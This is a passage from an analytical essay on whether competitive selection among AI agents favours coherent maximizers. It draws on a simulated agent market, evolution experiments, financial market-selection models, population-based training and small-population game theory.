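If we measure both traits in standard deviations and assume that offspring inherit them fully, `G_tt` and `G_aa` are 1 and `G_ta` is the correlation between the traits. As a stand-in for that correlation, we can use the 0.82 that Pilgrim and colleagues report across their agents. In a market that penalizes tokens and ignores accuracy, `β` is (−1, 0), so token use falls by 1 standard deviation and accuracy by 0.82. The table shows the results if the market keeps the same penalty on tokens but also rewards accuracy.

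| Reward for accuracy (`β_a`) | Change in token use | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.82 |
| 0.50 | −0.59 | −0.32 |
| 0.82 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 1.00 | −0.18 | +0.18 |
| 1.22 | 0 | +0.40 |

With a reward of 0.82, accuracy stops falling but agents still become briefer, because token use and accuracy aren't perfectly correlated. About two thirds of the variation in token use (0.82², or 0.67) is associated with accuracy. Selection can still act on the remaining third, favouring agents that write less without making more mistakes. With a reward of 1, equal to the penalty on tokens, agents become both briefer and more accurate. The collapse in accuracy therefore depends on a market that gives accuracy little or no weight.

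The results give a rough estimate of how large the fine for a wrong answer would have to be for careful agents to beat silent ones when tokens are also priced. A careful agent from the end of the accuracy market used 443 tokens per answer and was right 94% of the time, while a silent agent from the end of the token market used 160 tokens and was right 10% of the time. At one unit per token, the careful agent pays 283 units more per answer but is wrong 84 percentage points less often, so it comes out ahead if the fine is more than 283/0.84, or about 337 units. The fine in the accuracy market was 500. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a follow-up experiment that prices both traits, which could test this estimate.

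The same figures show a limit of the breeder's equation, which assumes that fitness changes linearly with each trait. With a fine of 400 units per mistake, a careful agent would lose about 467 units per answer to tokens and mistakes combined, and a silent one would lose 520. The first agents, which used about 310 tokens and were right 37% of the time, would lose about 562. Agents at both extremes would do better than those in the middle, so the population could initially move either way, depending on which variants appeared first. The equation works best for small changes over a few rounds.

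Using 0.82 for `G_ta` is also an approximation, because `G_ta` should include only the inherited part of the link, and 0.82 describes how agents behaved. The approximation is reasonable here because lasting differences between these agents come from their inherited prompts. The correlation was similar in each version of the experiment, from 0.78 in the neutral control to 0.82 in the accuracy market, so it seems to come from the model and not from selection. It could easily be different for other agents. Agents with a calculator would hardly need to write out their working, so selection for brevity might leave their accuracy almost unchanged.

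Coherence could be a correlated trait too, for example if writing out their reasoning makes agents' choices more consistent. Nobody has measured such links. If this one exists, the accuracy market and the token market could lead researchers to opposite conclusions about whether competition favors coherence. To predict what a real market would do, we would need to know everything it rewards and how each of those traits is linked to coherence.

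### Networks evolved under changing goals

The best-known comparison between fixed and changing scores concerns modularity. A network is modular if it has clusters with many connections inside them and few between them. Animals' brains and the chemical networks in cells tend to be modular, while simulated evolution usually produces networks that are not. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon proposed in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* that the difference comes from the unchanging goals in simulations.

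Kashtan and Alon evolved logic circuits and small neural networks. The neural networks received a pattern on a grid of eight pixels, and certain patterns on the left or right half counted as objects. Under a fixed goal, a network might always have to output whether there was an object on both sides. Under changing goals, the task switched every 20 generations between that and outputting whether there was an object on at least one side. Both tasks required the network to detect left and right objects, and they differed only in how it had to combine the two results. Modular networks evolved under the changing goals but not under the fixed ones. The likely reason is that a network with separate left and right detectors can adapt to each switch by rewiring one small part, while a tangled network may need changes throughout. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later showed mathematically how goals that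 share sub-problems can produce modularity and speed up evolution, in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009).

Modularity can evolve without changing goals. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used the same eight-pixel problem with a fixed goal but added a penalty for connections. They ran 50 trials with the penalty and 50 without, each for 25,000 generations. Their modularity score, Q, compares the number of connections inside clusters with the number expected in a random network. Q was 0.42 with the penalty and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs ended up in separate modules in 56% of the trials with the penalty and in none of the trials without it.

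The modular networks also adapted much faster when Clune and colleagues changed the goal. After a switch from "both sides" to "at least one side", they typically needed 3 generations, compared with 65 for networks that had evolved without the penalty on connections. Alternating goals also produced modular networks in these experiments, but the effect was weak when the goals changed slowly. As with tokens and accuracy, adding a second selection criterion changed a trait that neither criterion measured.

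Other results are less favourable to the original idea. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes a simulation of hosts and parasites in which the target alternates. It reports no increase in modularity for any combination of settings, and none when only half of the traits were involved.

The evidence from real organisms is also disputed. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007) compared 117 species of bacteria and found that those from more variable habitats had more modular metabolisms. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (Takemoto, 2013) repeated the analysis for 115 species. The correlation between habitat variability and modularity was 0.31 with an older database of chemical reactions and −0.03 with an updated one. Takemoto concludes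 that missing data probably produced the earlier result, though a better measure of variability might still reveal an effect.

A network's modularity doesn't determine whether it behaves like a coherent maximizer or a shard-like agent, because modules aren't drives. The left and right detectors, for example, supply information for a single task. A coherent maximizer could easily have one module that estimates prices and another that estimates reliability, and a tangled network could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A fixed score could still favour unified agents, and changing demands could favour agents with several drives that can be adjusted separately. But Kashtan and Alon's results don't establish this, because they studied how the parts of a network connect and not whether its choices are consistent.

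*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010) is a closer parallel. It argues that modularity can arise even when goals stay fixed. The same genes may have to produce different patterns of activity in different conditions, such as in different parts of the body, and modules let one pattern improve without spoiling another. An AI agent that must be cautious with medical records and fast with restaurant bookings faces a similar problem. Separate context-dependent rules might let it improve at one job without getting worse at the other. But this is only an analogy from small gene networks, and a single goal that takes context into account could produce the same behaviour.

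### When the rewards vary

Brennan and colleagues then consider agents that leave the sandbox. Suppose the environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule of conduct in the other 20%, and that within each generation it rewards the same choice for every copy of an agent. Copies that made the rewarded choice are copied again, and the others disappear. A lineage that always chooses the task wins in the sandbox, but here it dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule, which on average happens in the fifth generation. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies do the task and 20% follow the rule, for the same reason that a lineage of animals benefits from nesting both in the valley and on the hill.

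Giving an agent a second objective, such as following a rule, doesn't necessarily help it survive. If it weighs the task against the rule and always takes the option with the higher total, all its copies still act alike in any given situation, and the lineage dies out as soon as the environment rewards the other choice. An agent can therefore have consistent preferences, including a sensible concern for how it acts, and still die out where rewards vary.

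Brennan and colleagues also model agents that learn how to make this trade-off. If an agent has met a situation `n` times and the task was rewarded `k` times, the share of its copies that choose the task is:

`f = (1 + k) / (2 + n)`

The 1 and the 2 represent an even split before the agent has any experience. Suppose people rewarded the task in 20 of 100 encounters, so that about 21% of copies choose it. If the agent then goes into a sandbox that always rewards the task, it needs 60 more encounters before 50% of copies choose the task. If it had started with 1,000 encounters and the same proportion of rewards, it would need 600. More experience makes the trade-off harder to reverse, but which trade-off persists depends on what the agent's environments have rewarded. If an agent forgets old experience, the sandbox can change it more quickly.

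These results depend on every copy facing the same reward at the same time. If rewards are shared in only half of the generations and independent in the rest, the best share for the task rises from 80% to 88%. If rewards are always independent, the best strategy is to choose the task every time. Commercial agents probably face both kinds of risk. A regulator's ban affects every copy of a model at once, while a dissatisfied customer may drop only one copy. Brennan and colleagues tested their ideas on small neural networks and say this doesn't establish that deployed language models work the same way.

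### The case for fixed scores

Fixed scores make it easier to identify causes. Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately kept their market simple because in a more realistic one it would be harder to tell how each feature affected the agents. If prices, customers and rivals had also been changing, the difference between their two markets would have been much harder to interpret.

Some real markets also apply a narrow and fairly stable measure. Many public contracts go to the lowest bid that meets a written specification. A company that automatically sends each request to the cheapest model above some quality threshold uses a similar rule. A simulation with the same rule might predict quite well which agents win that company's requests, at least until the company changes the threshold. The simulation has to include the threshold, because otherwise the winners could be cheap agents that the company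 would never use.

A fixed score can also provide a one-sided test of the idea that competition produces maximizers, because a single unchanging score is about the easiest environment for producing them. If agents still made inconsistent choices after thousands of rounds, even though those choices clearly lowered their scores, that would be strong evidence against the idea. If they became consistent, that would be much weaker evidence for it. Stronger support would require evolving separate populations under several different scores, including some that change during the run, and then testing all of them on choices that none of the scores covered.

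## Do short runs show where selection ends up?

Whether an experiment is long enough depends on its run length (the number of rounds of selection before the experimenter stops) and its planning horizon (how far ahead an agent has to look to do well). Both matter for coherent maximizers, whose supposed advantage is that their choices stay consistent over the long run. A small advantage may not have time to show in a short run, and they may have no advantage if the planning horizon is short.

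The market that Pilgrim and colleagues built is short in both respects. Over 25 rounds, an average of about 18 new agents entered the accuracy market and about 50 entered the token market, so the population of 20 turned over roughly once in the first and two and a half times in the second. The researchers chose the number of rounds after a pilot. That is reasonable for showing that selection can work, but it means that a visible change within 25 rounds is weak evidence of how fast selection usually is.

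Even in a much longer run, planning beyond the current answer wouldn't help agents in that market, because they have no memory and an answer has no effect on the next problem.

Selection can remove agents that plan ahead before their plans become profitable. Pilgrim and colleagues choose parents by average profit per round played. Suppose an agent in such a market could spend 200 units in its first round on a tool that saves it 20 units in every round. After five rounds, its average profit is 20 units a round lower than that of an otherwise identical agent without the tool. The two are level after ten rounds, and after 25 the planner is ahead by 12 units a round. For the first nine rounds, the planner is less likely to become a parent and closer to bankruptcy.

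### How long a small advantage takes to show

The wealth-share equation that Blume and Easley use for betting markets shows roughly how long a run has to be. Suppose two equally rich and equally patient traders bet on event A, which has a true probability of 0.5 in every round. One trader believes the probability is 0.5, and the other believes it is 0.45. The accurate trader's log lead, the logarithm of the ratio of its wealth to its rival's, rises by 0.105 when A happens and falls by 0.095 when it doesn't. The lead grows by an average of 0.005 a round, but the standard deviation of each round's change is 0.10, 20 times as large.

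| Rounds | Average log lead | Standard deviation | Accurate trader's share of wealth at the average lead | Runs in which the accurate trader is behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 53% | 34.5% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 62% | 31% |
| 400 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 88% | 15% |
| 1,600 | 8.04 | 4.01 | over 99.9% | 2% |

An experimenter who ran this market once for 25 rounds and declared the richer trader the winner would be wrong about a third of the time. The average lead takes about 1,600 rounds to reach two standard deviations, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

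Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, give a general rule for this delay:

`τ = (s / ΔS)²`

Here `τ` is the number of periods, `s` is how many standard deviations of confidence we want, and `ΔS` is the advantage per period divided by the noise per period. For the two traders, `τ` is (2 / 0.05)², or 1,600 periods. If the advantage halves and the noise stays the same, `τ` becomes four times as large. The rule assumes that conditions stay constant and that luck in one period doesn't carry over into the next.

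This rule helps explain why 25 rounds were enough to change accuracy in the simulated market but might not be enough to change coherence. In the accuracy market, an agent that is right 94% of the time earns 285 units a round more than one that is right 37% of the time. The less accurate agent's results vary with a standard deviation of about 241 units, so the rule gives a delay of about three rounds. If an agent that is right 94% of the time has inconsistent preferences that waste 5 units a round, its results vary with a standard deviation of about 119 units, and the rule gives a delay of more than 2,200 rounds.

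The same arithmetic weakens the defence that even a tiny inconsistency compounds into a large loss. For a trader who wavers between betting 59% and 61%, the rule gives about 38,000 rounds before its loss to a steady 60% bettor can be distinguished from luck. The loss does eventually become large in this market if nothing else changes, but if the true probability moved every thousand rounds, a different trader could be ahead long before the inconsistency mattered.

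More runs can partly make up for shorter ones. If the better trader has an advantage from the start, the average of 64 independent 25-round runs would identify that trader about as reliably as one run of 1,600 rounds. But no number of 25-round runs will reveal an advantage that takes more than 25 rounds to appear.

### Estimates for financial markets

Economists have tried to estimate how long market selection takes using realistic numbers. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, models investors who misjudge how fast the economy grows. If all investors have the same preferences, those with wrong beliefs eventually lose out. But when Yan fitted the model to realistic values, the process was "excessively slow". Fedyk and Walden (2007), in *High-Speed Natural Selection in Financial Markets with Large State Spaces*, say that research from this period suggested selection might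 take hundreds of years.

Yan also finds that even a slight difference in preferences can let an investor with badly wrong beliefs dominate the market. In the example of the two traders, the mistaken one eventually wins if its discount factor is 0.96 and its rival's is 0.95. But after 25 rounds the accurate trader would still be ahead in about a third of runs, so a short experiment would give only weak evidence that the eventual winner had changed.

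Easley and Yang, in *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*, study an investor who cares directly about gains and losses on stocks and minds losses more than gains. With realistic parameter values, a rival without this trait eventually drives him out. Yet after 100 years he still has, on average, more than half of his initial share of the wealth. His influence on prices fades sooner because he stops buying stock. Selection therefore seems fast when measured by prices but hardly begun when measured by wealth. A 2% difference in patience is enough to let him dominate instead.

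A market may also have no single winner. Scholl and colleagues simulate a stock market with three strategies. Value investors buy what looks cheap, trend followers buy what has been rising, and noise traders buy and sell largely at random. Each strategy tends to earn less as more money follows it, so from most starting points the market tends on average towards a balance in which all three survive and earn about 2% a year. Individual runs fluctuate widely around that balance, and after 200 simulated years the strategies' shares of wealth were often more than 20% away from it.

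Selection slows down as it approaches such a balance, because the differences in returns shrink while the noise doesn't. This probably happened in the token market too, where the average initial agent went bankrupt in the fifth round and the average final agent could expect to last until the 17th. Selection removed the most wasteful agents quickly, but each further improvement would take longer.

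### Experiments that nearly stopped too early

In *Evolution isn't over until you click stop*, Randal Olson, who evolves digital animals, describes simulations he ran to learn which kinds of predator attack make prey evolve to swarm. In theory, an animal in a crowd is safer because a predator may take one of its neighbours instead. Olson ran the simulations for 1,200 generations, his usual length. One pattern of attack selected strongly for swarming and another selected weakly. Under a third, in which predators attacked at random, the prey didn't swarm, and he found no significant change since the first generation. He was ready to conclude that random attacks don't select for swarming.

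A colleague who worked on long-term evolution in bacteria asked whether the runs had been long enough. Olson extended them to 2,000 generations and found a small but statistically significant change in what had looked like a plateau. He then extended them to 10,000 and later to 50,000. Under random attacks, visible swarming took about 20,000 generations to evolve, roughly 20 times as long as under the other two patterns.

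The longer runs confirmed that the attacks that seemed to select most strongly at generation 1,200 did so. Olson was wrong only about the treatment in which he had found nothing. The same caution would apply to a test of coherence. If agents become more consistent within 25 rounds and a neutral control doesn't, that would show selection had this effect, even if the trend later reversed. If the agents don't become more consistent, 25 rounds can't distinguish weak selection from none.

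The bacteria come from Richard Lenski's long-term experiment, which began in 1988 with 12 identical populations of *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move a small sample of each population into fresh liquid. The bacteria feed on glucose, but the liquid contains about 12 times as much citrate, which the original strain can't use when oxygen is present. According to the original report, quoted in Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli*, for more than 30,000 generations none of the populations evolved to use citrate, although each had undergone billions of mutations. After about 15 years and 31,500 generations, bacteria in one population began to use it. Their descendants soon became much better at it and took over that population.

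Using 12 populations wouldn't have kept a researcher from wrongly concluding at generation 30,000 that they couldn't evolve to use citrate, because none had done so yet. After 60,000 generations, 11 of them still hadn't, so a researcher with only one population would probably have missed the change even in a run twice as long.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, investigated why the ability to use citrate took so long to evolve. They added a version of the first necessary mutation to bacteria frozen at different stages of the experiment, then let these bacteria compete with unaltered ones. The mutation raised fitness by about 1% in the original strain, although the evidence for this is weak. But other mutations at that time improved growth on glucose by more, and bacteria with those mutations outcompeted any that had the first citrate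 mutation. Later, the citrate mutation became harmful to many of the bacteria, lowering fitness in 11 of the 23 later strains tested, and by more than 20% in five of them. The ability to use citrate became likely to evolve only after further mutations had made the first one useful again and competition from more useful mutations had eased.

Agents could face the same obstacle on the way to coherence. An agent that checks some of its choices for consistency, but not enough to avoid serious mistakes, might do worse than one that never checks, even if thorough checking would beat both. Selection could then keep removing the intermediate agents. Whether this happens with language models is unknown, and it could depend on where a population starts. Minnich and Hovde, in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, argue that Lenski's strain lacked a working copy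 of a key gene, and that with another common strain all 12 populations would probably have evolved to use citrate quickly. If they are right, the long delay reflects the choice of strain as much as how evolution works. Pilgrim and colleagues likewise used one language model throughout, and another might respond to the same market much faster or slower.

Extrapolating from a short run is also risky because curves that fit the early data about equally well can have different endpoints. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* notes that 20 years earlier, a biologist might have expected Lenski's bacteria to reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, compared two curves for fitness `w` after `t` generations:

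`w = 1 + 0.7007 × t / (t + 4431)`

`w = (0.00515 × t + 1)^0.0950`

The first curve has an upper limit of about 1.7 times the original strain's fitness, with half of the total gain coming in the first 4,431 generations. The second rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit. Both fit the first 50,000 generations well, though the second fit better. From generation 40,000 to 60,000, the first curve predicts a further gain of 1.3% and the second predicts 3.9%. The average gain in the nine populations that researchers could measure was 5.1%. When fitted to shorter stretches of data, such as the first 20,000 generations, the first curve consistently underestimated later fitness.

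### Judging agents too soon

More frequent selection would fit more rounds into the same time, but it can also favour agents that improve quickly over those that would eventually do better. This problem occurs in population-based training, where poorly performing copies of a neural network adopt the weights and settings of better ones. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) reported consistent improvements in accuracy, training time and stability on a wide range of tasks. But Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) explain in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* that the method's preference for quick improvements sometimes hurts the final result.

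Their main example is the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each step of training. Lowering it usually improves performance immediately, because the network makes smaller changes and refines the solution it has. But good schedules keep the rate high for much of the training, so that the network can find a better solution before refining it. In population-based training, copies with a lower rate score better at the next comparison, and the others then adopt their settings. As a result, the population lowers its learning rate almost from the start and never finds the better solution. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs, networks trained with schedules found this way averaged 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule.

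Dalibard and Jaderberg proposed selecting some networks in the population for how fast they can improve. They divide the networks into sub-populations, one of which is still selected on current performance. Each network in the other sub-populations is judged using an extra network, called an evaluator, which copies its weights and continues training with the settings of a sub-population selected for shorter-term performance. The network's score depends on how quickly the evaluator improves compared with other evaluators at a similar level. A network with a high learning rate can therefore survive despite poor current performance if its weights are a good starting point for further training. With this method, accuracy on ImageNet rose to 76.5%, almost the same as with the hand-tuned schedule.

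The repair relies on the assumption that, of two networks with similar performance and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues consider this a strong assumption in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) and prefer to wait for the long-term results. They train four groups of eight agents to control simulated robots. The fastest group goes through selection every million training steps and the slowest every 50 million, so in a run of a billion steps the fastest has 1,000 rounds of selection and the slowest has 20.

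The groups also exchange agents. If an agent from a slower group outperforms one of the weaker agents in a faster group, the faster group copies its weights and settings. When a slower group copies from a faster one, it takes only the weights, because the settings may be good only for short-term gains. Doulazmi and colleagues report much better long-term results than with ordinary population-based training, which can eventually fall behind a method that picks settings at random and never selects during training. Selecting less often throughout would not have been a good solution, because bad agents would stay in use for longer.

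These studies select among training settings rather than goals, so they don't show whether frequent selection disfavors coherent maximizers. But the mechanism could easily apply to deployed agents. Suppose a company replaces its sales agents every week based on that week's sales. An agent that spends the week learning what customers need may lose its place to one that pushes them into quick purchases, even if the first agent would have sold more over the year. The company could run this process for a decade without ever rewarding a plan that takes longer than a week to pay off.

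### Would selection among AI agents be faster?

Deployed AI agents might go through 1,600 rounds in a day, so estimates from bacteria and stock markets could be far too pessimistic about the speed of selection. Financial research partly supports this objection. Fedyk and Walden show that selection can be much faster when investors bet on many stocks at once, because each stock is another test of their beliefs. In many cases, a market with 500 stocks would need only about a year to drive out irrational investors who would last some five centuries in a market with a single stock. Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013) estimate in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* that an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of his wealth in about 25 years.

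More trials help less if their results depend on the same luck. When Fedyk and Walden fitted their model to US stocks, driving out an irrational investor took about 50 years, presumably in part because real stocks tend to rise and fall together. Copies of one AI model can also succeed or fail together, for example when a website changes its layout and they all misread it. If `m` results have an average correlation of `ρ` with one another, they are worth only this many independent results:

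`m_eff = m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)`

With a correlation of just 0.01 between task results, 10,000 completed tasks give about as much information as 99 independent ones, and adding more tasks can never raise that figure above 100. A company can reduce the problem by giving rival agents the same tasks, so that an unusually hard batch affects them all. Pilgrim and colleagues did this in their market, but it doesn't remove bad luck that affects only one model.

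Reacting faster to results may not help either. Scholl and colleagues varied how strongly money flowed towards profitable strategies, from a tenth of the normal rate to three times the normal rate. This barely changed how quickly the market approached its long-run pattern, but changing the amount of noise had a substantial effect. If the same holds for AI agents, a company that switches suppliers after every good or bad week would mostly be responding to luck.

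The speed of selection also depends on which part of an agent is being selected. A firm that revises its prompts every day gets 365 rounds of selection a year. If developers release new weights every six months, selection among weights gets two rounds a year, and 25 rounds take more than 12 years. New weights can also change which prompts work best, so a firm may have to start selecting prompts again before a small advantage shows.

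Some results can't be sped up, however fast an agent works. An agent can answer thousands of questions in an hour, but a customer with a yearly contract decides only once a year whether to renew. Selection for cheap answers could therefore be very fast, while selection for keeping commitments or not undoing earlier work could take years. The supposed advantages of a coherent maximizer also tend to show up slowly. If companies choose agents mainly on quick results, faster selection could even work against agents that plan ahead.

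Researchers could test this by letting agents in a simulated market make investments that pay off after different delays, then comparing runs with selection every round, every ten rounds and every 50 rounds. The number of answers needed seems manageable. Pilgrim and colleagues collected 15,000 over 30 runs, and extending every run to 1,600 rounds would require 960,000. If agents became consistent planners only when selection was infrequent, the result for a real market would depend on how long its buyers wait before judging agents.

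## What do small populations do to the result?

Pilgrim and colleagues simulated a market of 20 agents, while a real economy may have millions of AI agents. In a small population, luck has more effect on the outcome, an agent can get ahead by hurting its rivals, and selection can penalize risk more heavily. Each of these can change which agents win. However, the real population may be smaller than the number of running agents suggests.

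### How often luck beats an advantage

The standard model of drift is the Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran proposed in 1958. In each step, one agent leaves a copy, and agents with a higher reproductive rate are more likely to be the one. The copy replaces another agent, picked at random. The steps continue until the whole population is of one type. Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak (2026), in *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process*, give the chance that a single mutant takes over a population of `N` agents:

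`ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)`

Here `r` is the mutant's reproductive rate, and every other agent's is 1. At every step, the number of mutants is `r` times as likely to rise as to fall. A mutant with no advantage or disadvantage has a `1/N` chance of taking over a population of `N` agents, because every agent is equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole population.

| Mutant's reproductive rate | Chance of taking over 20 agents | Chance of taking over 1,000 agents |
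|---|---|---|
| 5% higher | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Equal | 5% | 0.1% |
| 5% lower | 2.9% | Practically 0 |

Even a useful mutation usually disappears, because its first carrier may be replaced before it leaves any copies. Increasing the population from 20 to 1,000 agents doesn't improve a useful mutation's chance of taking over, but it almost rules out takeovers by neutral and harmful ones. If all three kinds were equally common, harmful mutations would account for about one in five takeovers among 20 agents. Among 1,000 agents, useful mutations would account for about 98% of takeovers.

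Suppose a researcher starts with ten consistent agents and ten inconsistent ones, and consistency raises the reproductive rate by 5%. In a Moran process, the consistent type would take over in only 62% of runs. The researcher would need about 70 runs to distinguish that from a coin toss, but Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version of their market only ten times. With 100 agents of each type, the consistent type would take over in 99% of runs.

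Strong selection is visible even in a small population. If consistency doubled the reproductive rate, consistent agents would win 99.9% of runs with 20 agents. This is why the drop in token use in the token market is convincing despite the market's small population. Chance also takes time to eliminate lineages. In a Moran process with 20 equally fit agents, an average of 361 replacements occur before everyone descends from one founder, and most runs of the token market reached that point after about 50.

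Simulations show the same dependence on population size. In one set from *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics* (Kolodny and Stern, 2017), the reproduction rule gave agents that gambled a slight edge over agents that played safe. Gamblers took over in 52.5% of runs with 10 agents, 95.5% with 100 and all runs with 1,000. A researcher who ran only the 10-agent simulations could easily have concluded that gambling made no difference.

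### Winning by hurting rivals

When there are few competitors, each can affect how well the others do. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that this undermines Friedman's argument for profit maximization. A firm with market power, meaning its decisions affect the market price, can give up some profit in a way that costs its rivals even more. The firm is then less likely to survive than if it had maximized profit, but more likely to survive than its profit-maximizing rivals. Schaffer calls this behaviour "spiteful", though it doesn't require ill will.

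As an invented example, suppose two companies sell the same AI service, and each task costs them $30 to provide. The price per task is $120 minus $1 for every thousand tasks they sell per day combined. If each maximizes its profit given what the other sells, each sells 30,000 tasks a day at $60 and earns $900,000. If one company then raises its sales to 45,000 while the other stays at 30,000, the price falls to $45, and the first company earns $675,000 while its rival earns $450,000. Investors who abandon whichever company earns less would therefore abandon the profit maximizer.

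The maximizer can respond, but doing so puts it further behind. It recalculates its best option every day, and its most profitable reply is to cut its own sales to 22,500, which raises the price to $52.50. It then earns about $506,000, while the stubborn company, which follows a fixed rule to sell 45,000 tasks, earns about $1,012,000, more than either earned at the start.

In *Economic Darwinism*, Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen (2006) model such a process, with newcomers sometimes replacing the agents with the lowest payoff and any agent occasionally changing its behaviour at random. For a large class of games, the behaviour that lasts is an equilibrium in relative payoffs, in which no agent can get ahead of the others by changing its behaviour. This generally differs from a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its own payoff by changing. Schaffer found that in a market with two firms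 like the one above, the equilibrium in relative payoffs is the competitive outcome, with price equal to cost. The two companies would each sell 45,000 tasks at $30, which benefits their customers but leaves the companies with no profit.

The newcomers in this model behave arbitrarily, because a company that fires a manager can't replace him with a clone of a better one. AI agents can be cloned, but this may not matter much, because Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen describe earlier work in which firms that imitate more successful rivals reach the same competitive outcome.

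### A contest with human players

A recent experiment tested this with people. Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, used a game in which `n` players compete for a prize worth `V`. Each player invests some money and receives a share of the prize in proportion to its share of the total investment. Lobbying and research races have a similar structure. If everyone maximizes profit, each player invests:

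`x = (n − 1) × V / n²`

A player who wants to do better than the others, and so to survive, should invest more:

`x = V / n`

| Players | Profit-maximizing investment, for a prize of 100 | Survival investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 25 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 |

With many players, each one has so little effect on the others that hurting them stops being useful. With few, the survival investment is safe even for a player who can't predict its rivals, because that player never earns less than the average of the others, whatever they do. Suppose there are four players and one makes the survival investment of 25. If the other three invest 10 each, this player makes a profit of 20.5 and the others make 8.2 each. If the others invest 40 each, everyone loses money, but this player loses 7.8 and the others lose 12.4 each.

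Duffy and colleagues recruited 336 students, with four playing at any time for a prize of 100. After each round, there was a 10% chance that one player had to leave and a new one replaced them. In half the sessions, the player with the lowest payoff in that round left. In the other half, a random player left, which makes these sessions a neutral control. All players knew the rule, and those who stayed longer had more chances to earn money.

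In theory, selection pressure should have raised investment from 18.75 to 25, but investment was lower with selection than without it. After the first three replacements, when most of the original players should have left, investment averaged 25.00 under selection and 27.70 in the control. Over whole sessions, the averages were 25.43 and 27.50, and that difference was not statistically significant. The theory correctly predicted investment under selection, but it assumed that players without selection pressure would maximize profit. Real players invested more than that, as people usually do in such games, so selection lowered their investment to the survival level instead of raising it.

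Even the direction of an effect may not carry over from a simulation to real agents, because it can depend on how the population behaves at the start. The same selection rule would presumably raise investment among profit maximizers and lower it among reckless bidders. Likewise, a simulation that starts with well-behaved language models could predict the wrong direction of change for agents that companies have already tuned to compete.

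Selection also made players more consistent, but it did not make them profit maximizers. Between replacements, the standard deviation of a player's investments was usually 10 to 15 points under selection, compared with 20 to 25 in the control. The players who lasted longest hardly reacted to their rivals. Investing close to 25 strongly predicted longer survival, but forecasting rivals' investments accurately did not.

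Duffy and colleagues give two explanations that are hard to reconcile. In one part of the paper they attribute the result mainly to players adapting to the threat of removal, and in another mainly to selection keeping the better players. The evidence for selection is stronger. New players started out much the same in both kinds of session, and under selection those who would survive at least two replacements were already closer to 25 in their first two rounds, missing it by 11.1 points on average, compared with 18.9 for the others. But the survivors also moved towards 25 during their first period, so they probably adapted somewhat too.

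Some ways of hurting rivals keep working in large populations. Pecho and colleagues study "replacers", agents whose copies always displace an agent of another type. A replacer with no other advantage has about a 16% chance of taking over a population of 20, compared with 5% for an ordinary mutant. In a population of 1,000, the chances are about 2.5% and 0.1%. If mutations are rare, replacers can dominate a large population even when they reproduce at little more than a third of the normal rate, mainly because they are hard to displace. A company whose new agent takes customers from competitors but never from its own older agents would have a similar advantage.

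### Extortion and generosity

Population size also affects whether strategies that exploit others succeed in repeated interactions. The usual model is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. In a common version, each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the other player gets 5.

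*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) studies strategies that let a player fix a linear relationship between its own score and its opponent's. An extortionate player might ensure that its score exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection, by three times as much as its opponent's does. A generous player might ensure that its score falls short of 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, by twice as much as its opponent's does. When these two meet, the extortioner averages 2.2 and the generous player 1.4.

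An extortioner does badly against its own kind, however, because two of them hold each other to 1, while two generous players earn 3 each. Suppose everyone plays everyone else, and half the population is of each type. The average scores are then:

| Population | Extortionate players | Generous players |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 1.93 |
| 20 | 1.63 | 2.16 |

The extortioner wins only in the population of two, where it never faces another extortioner. Stewart and Plotkin find more generally that generous strategies of this kind resist replacement in all but the smallest populations and can also displace uncooperative ones. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) also reports that selection favours extortioners only in small populations and that average payoffs rise with population size. A simulation with very few agents could therefore make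 competition look more ruthless than it would be among many.

Extortion may still be a successful strategy in a large population if extortioners never deal with one another. The 2012 paper includes a simulation of 80 hosts, each with its own 25 symbionts, in which the hosts eventually used extortion to make their symbionts cooperate. Sales agents that deal only with buyers are in a similar position.

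Group size, the number of agents in each interaction, is separate from population size. In the experiment by Willis and colleagues, larger groups favoured selfishness even though the population stayed the same size.

### When small populations favour caution

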